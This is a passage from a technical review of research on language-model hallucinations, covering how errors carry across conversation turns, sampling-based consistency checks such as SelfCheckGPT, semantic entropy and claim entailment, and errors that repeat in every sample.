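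| Model | Error rate after its own answers | Error rate after correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 76% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50% | 61% |

Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style of the correct answers disrupted the models. The reference answer to a question about Bruce Willis's real first name, for example, is just "walter". Replacing every answer, not just the wrong ones, could therefore have hidden a small benefit from the corrections. The researchers propose replacing only the wrong answers, which would be a better test. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a large build-up of errors. The smallest Gemma model's error rate stayed flat for 400 turns, even though three-quarters of the answers in its history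 were wrong.

### Conversations that build on earlier answers

Studies of connected conversations usually find more errors in later turns. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) took 238 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions. They asked five models each patient's questions in order and had GPT-4o compare the replies with the doctor's. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first and third turns. Depending on the model, an answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong answer as after other answers.

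Those ratios reflect more than error propagation. A difficult medical case is likely to produce several wrong answers whatever the model said first. The patients also wrote their follow-up questions in response to the doctor, but the model saw its own earlier replies instead of the doctor's. If the doctor had recommended a blood test and the model had not, a question about the test might have confused the model even if its first answer was reasonable.

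Mathematics problems provide better evidence about causes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues, who split word problems into pieces and revealed them over several turns. All 15 models did substantially worse than when they saw the whole problem at once, mainly because they guessed at missing information and offered solutions too early. When the 2026 study removed the models' earlier replies from the context but kept the user's messages, accuracy partly recovered, so the earlier replies must have caused some of the errors.

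*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) studied tasks in which the user reveals the instructions gradually, and traced 70 to 90 percent of the errors to the model's earlier replies. This figure covers more than false claims that lead to other false claims, because it includes errors from replies that seemed correct when the model gave them but became misleading once the user added information.

Models seem to repeat fabricated sources less often. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that 3 to 20 percent of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

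Another result looks relevant but is much weaker evidence. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six small models questions about common misconceptions and added more text to the prompt over 15 rounds, after a baseline round with no added text. The added text was either relevant with subtle errors, or irrelevant or misleading. With relevant text, the share of answers that the study classed as hallucinations rose from 78–90 percent in the first round to 90–92 percent in the last. With irrelevant text, it rose from 88–96 percent to 100 percent by the fifth round.

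GPT-4o wrote the added text, so the experiment does not show what models do with their own errors. Hallucination rates also started so high that they had little room to rise, partly because the study counted an answer as a hallucination if any of three automatic tests flagged it. One of those tests flagged any name or number missing from the reference answers.

A more serious problem with the published figures is that, in later rounds, all six models have the same score for similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places. In rounds 7 and 15, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B have identical results on every reported measure of answer quality and hallucination. Different models would almost never produce such results independently. The program may have scored the added text, which was the same for every model, along with the answers. The reported rise is therefore poor evidence that errors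 build up.

### Why dependence matters

The conflicting results make more sense if errors carry over mainly when the model needs its earlier output to produce the next answer. If someone asks about Marta Ellingrud and then about the capital of Peru, the model has no reason to use its first answer. But if the second question is what Ellingrud said when she received her medal, the model has to either build on the false claim or retract it.

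Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, observed both kinds of work in one task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it copied a code, added two numbers and wrote how many records it had processed so far. The code and the sum depended only on the current record, but the simplest way to get the count was to add one to the previous count.

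In undisturbed runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of the two computers that Serval used. On one computer, the error rate for codes and sums stayed below half a percent per step throughout, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's counts at about the hundredth record and let the run continue. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When Serval put the right count in front of every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

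Serval planted the wrong count in only one small model, and the instructions effectively told the model to continue its own count. But the experiment shows that an error can persist indefinitely in one part of a task without a general decline in accuracy. It also suggests a more practical remedy than asking the model to check itself, if another program keeps a reliable record of the correct value.

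Logical dependence is too narrow to explain all the results. No item in the DNA task logically depends on another, yet corrupting earlier items considerably worsened the model's performance, probably because it used them to keep its place. Trivia questions require neither earlier answers nor a place in a sequence.

Most claims in a biography are more like trivia questions, because they don't depend on one another. Ellingrud's birth year does not determine where she sailed. Similarly, in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a false detail in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies did not make the rest less accurate. Ellingrud's speech is more like Serval's count, because the model could hardly have included it without first mentioning the medal.

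## Checking an answer against repeated samples

A model that has learned a fact well usually states it every time someone repeats the prompt. When the model is guessing, random sampling tends to produce a different guess each time. A self-consistency check draws several answers to the same prompt and rates the claims they share as more reliable. It needs no reference source, but it cannot catch a false claim that recurs in every sample.

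### Voting on short answers

The simplest check is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and drew 40 solutions to each problem. They then ignored the reasoning and chose the most common final answer:

chosen answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. If 22 of the 40 solutions end in 18 and the rest end in other numbers, the vote picks 18. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gain was only 1.7 points. Wrong calculations can end in many different numbers, but a model that has learned something false may repeatedly pick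 the same wrong option.

Weighting solutions by the probability the model assigned them did not help (74.1 percent). Wang and colleagues found that the model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. Agreement between samples therefore contained information that the probability of a single solution did not.

The vote does not measure the quality of the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) report that even detectors designed to evaluate reasoning often depend on the final answer. Replacing or removing that answer greatly changed the performance of several detectors.

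Voting works only if a program can detect when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues noted that it could extend to prose if someone found a good way to measure whether two texts agree. Two biographies of Marta Ellingrud will almost never match word for word. They may agree on her profession, disagree on her birth year and describe different expeditions, so a single verdict on the whole text would be of little use. The check has to work on smaller pieces. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a rewritten sentence may be about her family when the original was about her profession, so rewriting one sentence at a time is not enough.

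### Comparing sentences with whole samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared each sentence of an answer with complete alternative answers. They tested the method on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model:

1. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each of 238 subjects, nearly all of them people, from a dataset called WikiBio.
2. It wrote 20 more passages about each subject at a temperature of 1.
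3. For each sentence in the original passage, another model judged whether each of the 20 samples supported it.
4. The average of the 20 judgements gave the sentence its score.

In the most accurate version, ChatGPT answered yes or no to the question of whether a sample supported the sentence. The score of sentence i over N samples is

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

where xᵢₙ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for an unclear reply. A high score is a warning sign. A cheaper version uses a small model trained to judge entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. That model produces raw scores for entailment (zₑ) and contradiction (z_c), and xᵢₙ becomes

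exp(z_c) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c))

An even simpler version counts how often each word of a sentence occurs across all the passages and judges the sentence by its rarest word.

Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 original sentences. The next table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure on which random guessing scores the share of sentences that belong to the target class. The middle column leaves out passages that were false from beginning to end:

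| Method | Finding sentences with any error | Finding wholly false sentences in partly true passages | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT's yes or no | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

The score of 93.4 is high partly because errors were so common. The middle column is closer to what a reader needs, which is to find the invented sentences in an otherwise reasonable biography, and even the best version was far from reliable at that. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, ChatGPT's score in that column rose to 65.3, but its score for finding any error barely changed.

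Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. Rankings of whole passages based on the scores had a correlation with human judgements of accuracy of 0.76 with 4 samples and 0.78 with 20.

The method's main weakness is that it scores whole sentences. A sentence that gives Ellingrud's true profession and a false birth year gets one score, so the score cannot show which fact is wrong.

### Measuring how far answers scatter

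To compute semantic entropy, the measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, Farquhar and colleagues group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. If P(c) is the probability of meaning c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. In that case, P(c) is the share of sampled answers with meaning c, which worked about as well as using the probabilities.

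For long texts, the method turns each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. It writes six questions that each claim could answer.
3. The original model gives three new, very short answers to each question.
4. A program computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

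Suppose one question is when Ellingrud was born. The biography gives 1874, and the new answers are 1874, 1871 and 1868. Across all four answers, the three meanings have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.04. It would range from 0 if all four years matched to ln 4, or about 1.39, if they all differed. If more than half the new answers say that the information is unknown or unavailable, the method treats the uncertainty as maximal.

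Farquhar and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than GPT-4 did when asked whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a stronger alternative in which GPT-4 saw the new answers before judging the claim, although that method did slightly better once the most suspicious fifth of the claims was removed. With only 45 false claims, small differences between methods are weak evidence. In a much larger test of six open models on short questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for a version that counted every wording as a different answer, regardless of meaning.

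The prompt for each new answer includes the biography so far, so the check may miss errors that follow from earlier ones. When the model answers a question about Ellingrud's speech, the invented medal is already in its context. It could easily answer three times that she thanked her crew, which would make the speech look like a well-known fact.

### Counting the samples that support a claim

A more direct method splits only the original answer into claims and checks how many of the other answers support each one. In the notation of Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the score of claim s is

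c(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ pₑ(yⱼ, s)

where m is the number of samples and pₑ(yⱼ, s) is the probability, according to an entailment model, that sample yⱼ entails the claim. A high score means more trust, the reverse of SelfCheckGPT's scale.

Suppose the model writes ten more biographies of Ellingrud. Nine call her a polar explorer and two say she won the Halvorsen Medal. If the entailment model gives every judgement a probability of 0 or 1, the claim about her profession scores 0.9 and the claim about the medal scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first claim and flags the second.

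The eight biographies that omit the medal don't contradict the claim that she won it, and methods score such omissions differently. Plain entailment counts an omission against the claim, while a score based on the absence of contradiction would give the claim almost full marks. SelfCheckGPT's entailment formula leaves out the neutral category, so for a sample that omits the medal, it compares only the small probabilities of contradiction and entailment. If the entailment model gives a sample a 98 percent chance of being neutral, 1.5 percent of contradicting the claim and 0.5 percent of entailing it, the formula turns this into a 75 percent chance of contradiction.

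When samples that omit a claim count against it, the check can remove true claims. If only four of the ten biographies mention the expedition to Spitsbergen, that claim scores 0.4 and the threshold removes it, even though it is true. The score measures how often a model mentions a claim, which is related both to whether the claim is true and to how prominent the fact is.

Graph scoring tries to get more out of the same samples. It splits all the answers into claims, merges duplicates, and draws a line between a claim and every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's lines gives the ordinary entailment score. Other measures take the rest of the network into account. For example, closeness is high if a claim can reach the other claims and answers in few steps:

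closeness(s) = (m + 2(K − 1)) / Σᵥ dist(s, v)

Here K is the number of different claims, m is the number of answers, and dist(s, v) is the number of lines on the shortest path from s to v. The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, so a claim that every answer contains scores 1. Two claims that each appear in two answers have the same entailment score, but their closeness can differ. If the two answers containing the first claim share other claims with the remaining eight, while the two containing the second describe an entirely different career, the first claim will usually have the higher closeness.

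### Five models and 900 subjects

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote biographies of 500 people from FActScore and short texts about 400 other subjects: 100 chemical elements, 100 scientific laws, 100 nerves and 100 mountains. For each prompt, the model wrote one answer to be checked and ten samples to compare it with. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia. Depending on the model, 65 to 79 percent of the claims about people and 68 to 74 percent of the claims about the other subjects were supported.

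The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model:

| Method | People | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph scoring | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Asking the model how confident it is in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
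| Best method for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The best claim-level method reached 0.73 to 0.80 for people and 0.67 to 0.72 for the other subjects. This is clearly better than guessing, but at 0.75 a false claim outranks a true one in a quarter of comparisons. Graph scoring often did better than claim entailment, but never by more than 0.01.

Plain entailment outperformed both of its variants for every model and both sets of subjects. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, it had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the version that leaves out the neutral category and 0.72 for the absence of contradiction. A detail's absence from the other samples seems to be useful evidence that it is false, since other samples often don't mention an invented detail. This may help with follow-on errors such as Ellingrud's speech.

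The results for science and geography may be lower because of how the subjects were chosen. The people in FActScore range from famous to obscure, so a detector can get a higher AUROC by ranking claims about famous people above claims about obscure ones, even if it cannot separate true claims from false ones about the same person. The other subjects were the 100 in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles, so they vary less in how well known they are. Consistent with this explanation, the correlation between an answer's average entailment score and its accuracy was 0.56 to 0.73 for biographies but only 0.09 to 0.50 for the other subjects. Finding the false claims within one answer is probably harder than the AUROC for people suggests.

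Errors in the labels may have made the detectors look worse than they are. When GPT-4o labeled a sample of the same claims, it agreed with Gemini on 89 to 92 percent of them. Agreement on whole sentences was lower, at 82 to 85 percent, which may partly explain why the detectors did worse on sentences than on claims. A bigger reason is probably that a sentence contained about five claims on average, so a single score often covered both true and false claims.

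Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of claim entailment by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend claim entailment with about five samples as the default. The check worked about as well on the two Gemini models, which reason before they answer, as on the others.

Checking agreement between samples may work less well for very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on short questions. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.638, lower than the 0.688 for the models' own evaluation of their answers. Semantic entropy gave higher warning scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. But these results pool three sets of questions with very different error rates, so they partly reflect differences between the sets.

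### Why questions about single claims did poorly

The poor results for questions about claims are surprising, since the method is modelled on long-form semantic entropy. Bouchard and colleagues blame the small size of the claims. For example, one claim is that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows her career well could answer "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" in five different ways, all of them true. Rewording the question doesn't help, because "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the expected answer.

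A sentence listing all five professions is easier to turn into a question, because the full list is the only complete answer. This helps explain why, for most models, questions about whole sentences did better than questions about single claims, even though sentences are otherwise harder to check. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger claims, about seven per biography instead of more than twenty, and asked six questions about each claim instead of one.

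The problem should be smaller for claims with a single correct answer. The question of when Ellingrud was born has only one, so differing answers are a real warning. Models also often fabricate details of this kind, such as birth years, birthplaces and the names of spouses. Bouchard and colleagues did not report results by type of claim, so an average over all kinds of claims could hide good performance on these.

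### What filtering removes

A program can also use consistency scores to edit an answer. It deletes the claims with low scores, and a language model writes a new text from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less consistent half of the claims from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Accuracy also rose for the other models, by varying amounts.

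The average biography in that test had about 22 claims. Applying the accuracy figures to all of them gives a rough idea of what is lost:

| | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| False claims | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The filter removes more than four-fifths of the false claims and nearly two-fifths of the true ones. This is a better tradeoff than Spataru and colleagues found for Llama 2, where stopping each biography at the ideal point would have removed more than half of the supported claims. The filter also does not require knowing in advance which claims are false.

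Whether the shorter biography is better depends on how much the reader wants to know. On F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, filtering raises the score from about 84 to 94 percent if ten true claims are enough, but lowers it from about 75 to 63 percent if the reader wants twenty. Filtering also favours facts that most readers could easily find elsewhere, because a well-known profession appears in nearly every sample, while a true but unusual detail may appear in only one or two. Graph scoring can make up for some of this loss by adding well-supported claims from the other samples.

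Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer also looks more certain than the original. The reader cannot see how many doubtful claims were removed, and the errors that remain are the ones the samples agreed on. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and every claim's score alongside the edited text.

Choosing a threshold is also difficult. The researchers tuned one on half of Llama 4's claims about people and tested it on the science and geography claims, then did the reverse. They conclude that thresholds carry over well if the scoring method stays the same. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of kept claims that are true and the share of true claims that are kept. For claim entailment, the borrowed thresholds scored 0.81 on people and 0.83 on the other subjects. But most of the claims were true, so keeping every claim would have scored about 0.81 and 0.85.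 The test therefore doesn't show that a useful threshold carries over. A user who cares more about removing false claims than about keeping true ones would need a stricter threshold, and labelled examples to set it.

### Distrusting what follows an inconsistent claim

Counting agreement treats each claim separately, but false claims are sometimes related. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote five biographies of him, and three called him an Irish architect. One described an architecture firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. The claim that he was an architect still had a support score of 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5. When the researchers asked the model for Byrne's profession in a separate session, it answered architect once and civil engineer twice.

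IUQ, short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, combines the two kinds of evidence:

1. The model writes five answers, and a program computes for each claim the share of answers that support it.
2. The model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question three times without seeing its draft.
3. It estimates how strongly those answers contradict the claim and the claims before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for claim j is its inconsistency, uⱼ.
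4. Each claim receives its own inconsistency plus a share of the inconsistency of earlier claims, which fades with distance.
5. The method lowers its trust in a claim when few answers support it or when this total is high.

The total for claim i is

W(i) = Σⱼ uⱼ · exp(−λ(i − j))

where j runs from the first claim up to i itself, and λ sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose Ellingrud's medal has an inconsistency of 0.7, the speech has 0.1, the earlier claims have none, and the effect halves with each step. The total for the speech is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.45. Without the carry-over it would be 0.1, because an invented speech may not contradict anything.

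Fan and colleagues tested the method on six models. On biographies of 50 people, its average AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for counting supporting answers and 0.841 for closeness. On 50 other topics, the averages were 0.740, 0.723 and 0.714, respectively. On GPT-4o's biographies, the method did no better than closeness.

Most of the improvement over counting supporting answers came from the separate questions, and only about a quarter came from passing distrust on to later claims. In a test with four of the models, counting supporting answers alone gave an average AUROC of about 0.825 for biographies and 0.717 for the other topics. The full method reached 0.856 and 0.738, which fell to 0.849 and 0.733 when distrust was not carried over. Another version added up all earlier inconsistencies without letting them fade, and for biographies it scored 0.812, worse than no carry-over at all.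 If false claims made everything after them less reliable, adding up the inconsistencies should have helped. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the weak, short-range correlations that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies.

The researchers present another experiment as confirmation that earlier claims matter, but it changed two things at once. They compared the separate answers with the claims after the one in question, instead of the claims up to and including it, so the comparison lost both the earlier claims and the claim itself. AUROC for biographies fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The experiment cannot show that using later claims instead of earlier ones caused this drop, because the claim itself can reveal a contradiction without any earlier claims. For example, an answer of "civil engineer" contradicts the claim that Byrne was an architect, whatever came before that claim.

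Chain-of-verification also has a model answer separate questions about its draft, but uses the answers to rewrite the text.

### What the checks cost and what the scores mean

The methods differ far more in cost than in accuracy. These are the approximate requirements for one biography of 5 sentences and 25 claims, worked out from the formulas that Bouchard and colleagues give for their set-up, with ten samples or, for the questions, six answers each:

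| Method | Extra texts the model must write | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence entailment | 10 | 50 |
| Claim entailment | 11 | 250 |
| Graph scoring | 31 | 750 |
| Questions about each claim | 176 | 125 |

Rewriting the answer after filtering takes one more text. With five samples, claim entailment needs only 6 extra texts and 125 comparisons. Answers to questions are much shorter than biographies, so the last row overstates how much computation its method needs, but the method still takes a lot of computation for its accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues' version needs 20 model calls per claim, two to write the six questions and 18 to answer them.

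The comparisons take little compute with a small entailment model. On one modest graphics processor, claim entailment took about 2.5 hours per model and set of subjects, and graph scoring took 7.5 hours. Using a large language model as the judge costs more. Manakul and colleagues estimated that comparing their 1,908 sentences with 20 samples each would cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3, at 2023 prices.

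Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses about 47 percent more tokens than graph scoring. Their baseline includes the tokens used to check the claims against Wikipedia, a step users would not need. Without it, the increase is about 81 percent.

None of these scores is a reliable probability. If a score were well calibrated, about 20 percent of the claims with a score of 0.2 would be true. Bouchard and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores and the actual share of true claims. For claim entailment, the gap was 0.10 to 0.15 for people and 0.14 to 0.17 for the other subjects. Some graph measures had gaps of about 0.6 to 0.8, mainly because of their scale. PageRank, for example, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph. With about 80 claims and answers, the average score is close to 0.01 even if most of the claims are true. Such scores can still rank claims,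 but a reader who took them as probabilities would reject nearly every claim.

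## Errors that repeat in every sample

Agreement between samples measures how stable a model's answer is, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA, a small open model, which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered baseball in all three samples, but the correct answer is football. A self-consistency check would have rated the wrong answer as highly reliable.

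A repeated error is a false claim that a model gives in most or all samples. Some of these errors probably come from the training text. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The correct answer is magnesium, but the same mistake appears on many websites. Other repeated errors come from confusing related ideas, such as a new moon and a full moon.

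Models can score about equally badly on two tests and still make very different kinds of errors. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several versions, such as with the options reordered. Accuracy was roughly 25 to 30 percent on both TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Med-HALT (medicine). On TruthfulQA the models mostly gave the same wrong answer in every version, while on Med-HALT they changed their answers to more than half of the questions. An agreement check would therefore catch many of the medical errors but few of the misconceptions. It would also reject some right answers, because the models were consistently correct on only 15 to 20 percent of the questions.

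### Why no threshold separates them

Suppose a set of biographies contains 900 true claims and 100 false ones, and the model repeats 600 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones in nearly every sample. All 630 have agreement scores close to 1, so a threshold strict enough to remove the 30 false claims would also remove the 600 true ones. A threshold that keeps those 600 can remove at most the other 70 false claims. Even if it removed all 70 and no true claims, the 30 repeated errors would remain, making up about 3 percent of the claims left.

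Drawing more samples doesn't help catch these errors. It gives a better estimate of how often the model makes a claim, but a false claim that repeats in every sample is just as frequent as a true one that does.

A respectable average can hide the problem. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If a detector scores 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.50 on the 30 percent that repeat, the total is

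0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

The best sampling methods scored about this well on biographies, although repeated errors may not be the only reason they did no better.

### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues used a strict definition of a repeated error:

1. A model answers a short question with greedy decoding, and another model checks the answer against a reference.
2. If the answer is wrong, the first model answers 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5.
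3. A program checks whether the answers entail one another. The error counts as repeated only if all 16 answers mean the same thing.

An error doesn't count as repeating in every sample if even one sample deviates, but the low temperature makes deviations rarer. If a model at temperature 1 has an 80 percent chance of giving one wrong answer and a 20 percent chance of giving another, it will give the first answer in all 15 samples only 3.5 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the chance of the first answer rises to 94 percent, and all 15 samples match 40 percent of the time.

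The researchers tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Larger models were therefore more accurate, but agreement checks could catch a smaller share of their errors. One possible reason is that larger models give the same answer more consistently, so some errors that vary in smaller models repeat in larger ones.

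Consistency may also be a poor guide for choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* compared 10 leading models and found that the more consistent ones were more prone to mistakes in a clinical test. However, it measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when writing and when evaluating, not whether its samples agree with each other.

### How four kinds of detector perform

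Tan and colleagues then tested four detectors on each kind of error separately. One used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Another asked the model whether its answer was true. The third was semantic entropy. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions, with the probe tested on a different set from the one it learned from:

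| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy's performance fell the most, almost by definition, because it measures how much samples vary and repeated errors are the ones whose samples don't vary. It can even do worse than guessing, because true answers sometimes vary. The declines for the probe and for asking the model are more informative, since neither method compares samples. They suggest that repeated errors also look more like true answers inside the model than other errors do.

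Darshan and colleagues tried to remove this circularity. They tested four models on three sets of questions, with three samples per question, and called an error repeated if at least two samples gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. They then kept the same two groups but measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but varying errors remained easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

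In a stricter test, they sorted the errors using nine samples and scored them using nine others. The gap was about 0.3 on the trivia questions but only 0.02 to 0.07 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame. The test covered only one model and 50 questions per set, but PopQA is the set closest to the content of biographies.

### How common repeated errors are

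Estimates of how many errors repeat depend heavily on what counts as the same answer. Darshan and colleagues found that 16 to 77 percent of errors repeated when they matched answers by shared words, but only 7 to 56 percent when answers had to entail each other. Some of the errors they counted as repeated were not fabrications. For example, when asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama 3.1 8B replied three times that several cathedrals have that name and that it could not tell.

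The question alone does not determine whether an error repeats. LLaDA and another model, Dream, got the same 347 questions wrong. On 57 percent of these, one model repeated its error while the other gave varying wrong answers. For the title of Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Both models write by gradually filling in a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time, so the percentage may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

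### Confident errors after post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions. It may also make the model's errors more stable from sample to sample. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, using 22,267 short questions. The study counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95 percent. Each model made 38 to 104 confident errors before post-training and 560 to 2,061 afterwards, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

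They also followed Llama 3.1 8B through a post-training process whose intermediate versions are public:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After learning from example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for answers a program can check | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

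Confident errors therefore increased partly because confidence rose in all answers, right or wrong. But confidence also became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct.

Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question behind these errors at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4 percent of the confident errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3 percent in Qwen3-8B. Only about 7 percent of Mistral's new answers and 6 percent of Qwen's were right. Agreement between the ten samples was barely better than guessing at separating confident errors from confident right answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced persistence to 44 and 50 percent, but it also made the right answers vary more, and AUROC rose only to 0.548 and 0.525.

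Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The table that gives Qwen's AUROC as 0.516 also reports that agreement could catch 95 percent of the errors with no false alarms, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95. The low figure is more believable because it fits the high persistence. The paper also gives two counts of Qwen3-8B's confident errors after post-training, 1,768 and 924, and two counts before it. The increase was 35-fold or 10-fold, depending on which pair is right.

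These errors also made up only about 5 to 16 percent of all errors by the post-trained models. An AUROC near 0.5 does not describe how well agreement checks work on chatbots in general. Counting supporting samples worked much better in the biography tests by Bouchard and colleagues, where all five models were also post-trained.

A model may repeat an error even when it knows the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be certain of a false answer in such cases. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this is more common for well-known facts. The first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens in 46 to 56 percent of confident errors on trivia questions, but in only 21 to 28 percent of those on PopQA.

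### Combining consistency with confidence

A model can repeat an answer to which it gives a low probability, so token probabilities may reveal some errors that agreement misses. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by both signals and predicts which checks can catch each type:

| | Samples differ | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: agreement or another model | Entrenched: only a model with independent training |
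| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: any of the three | Knotted: token probability or another model |

All these checks did worst on a set of 500 questions that have no answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B made up confident answers to about 90 percent of them. Between 62 and 72 percent of the responses fell into the entrenched group, and no detector had an AUROC above 0.59. Checking against another model could not help much, because that model had no correct answer to compare with either.

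The 62 percent figure for Llama is better evidence of repetition than the roughly 72 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini. For those two models, Chauhan measured consistency by exact matches between responses, and every response scored zero. The measure therefore could not separate consistent responses from inconsistent ones, and token probability alone determined how they were sorted.

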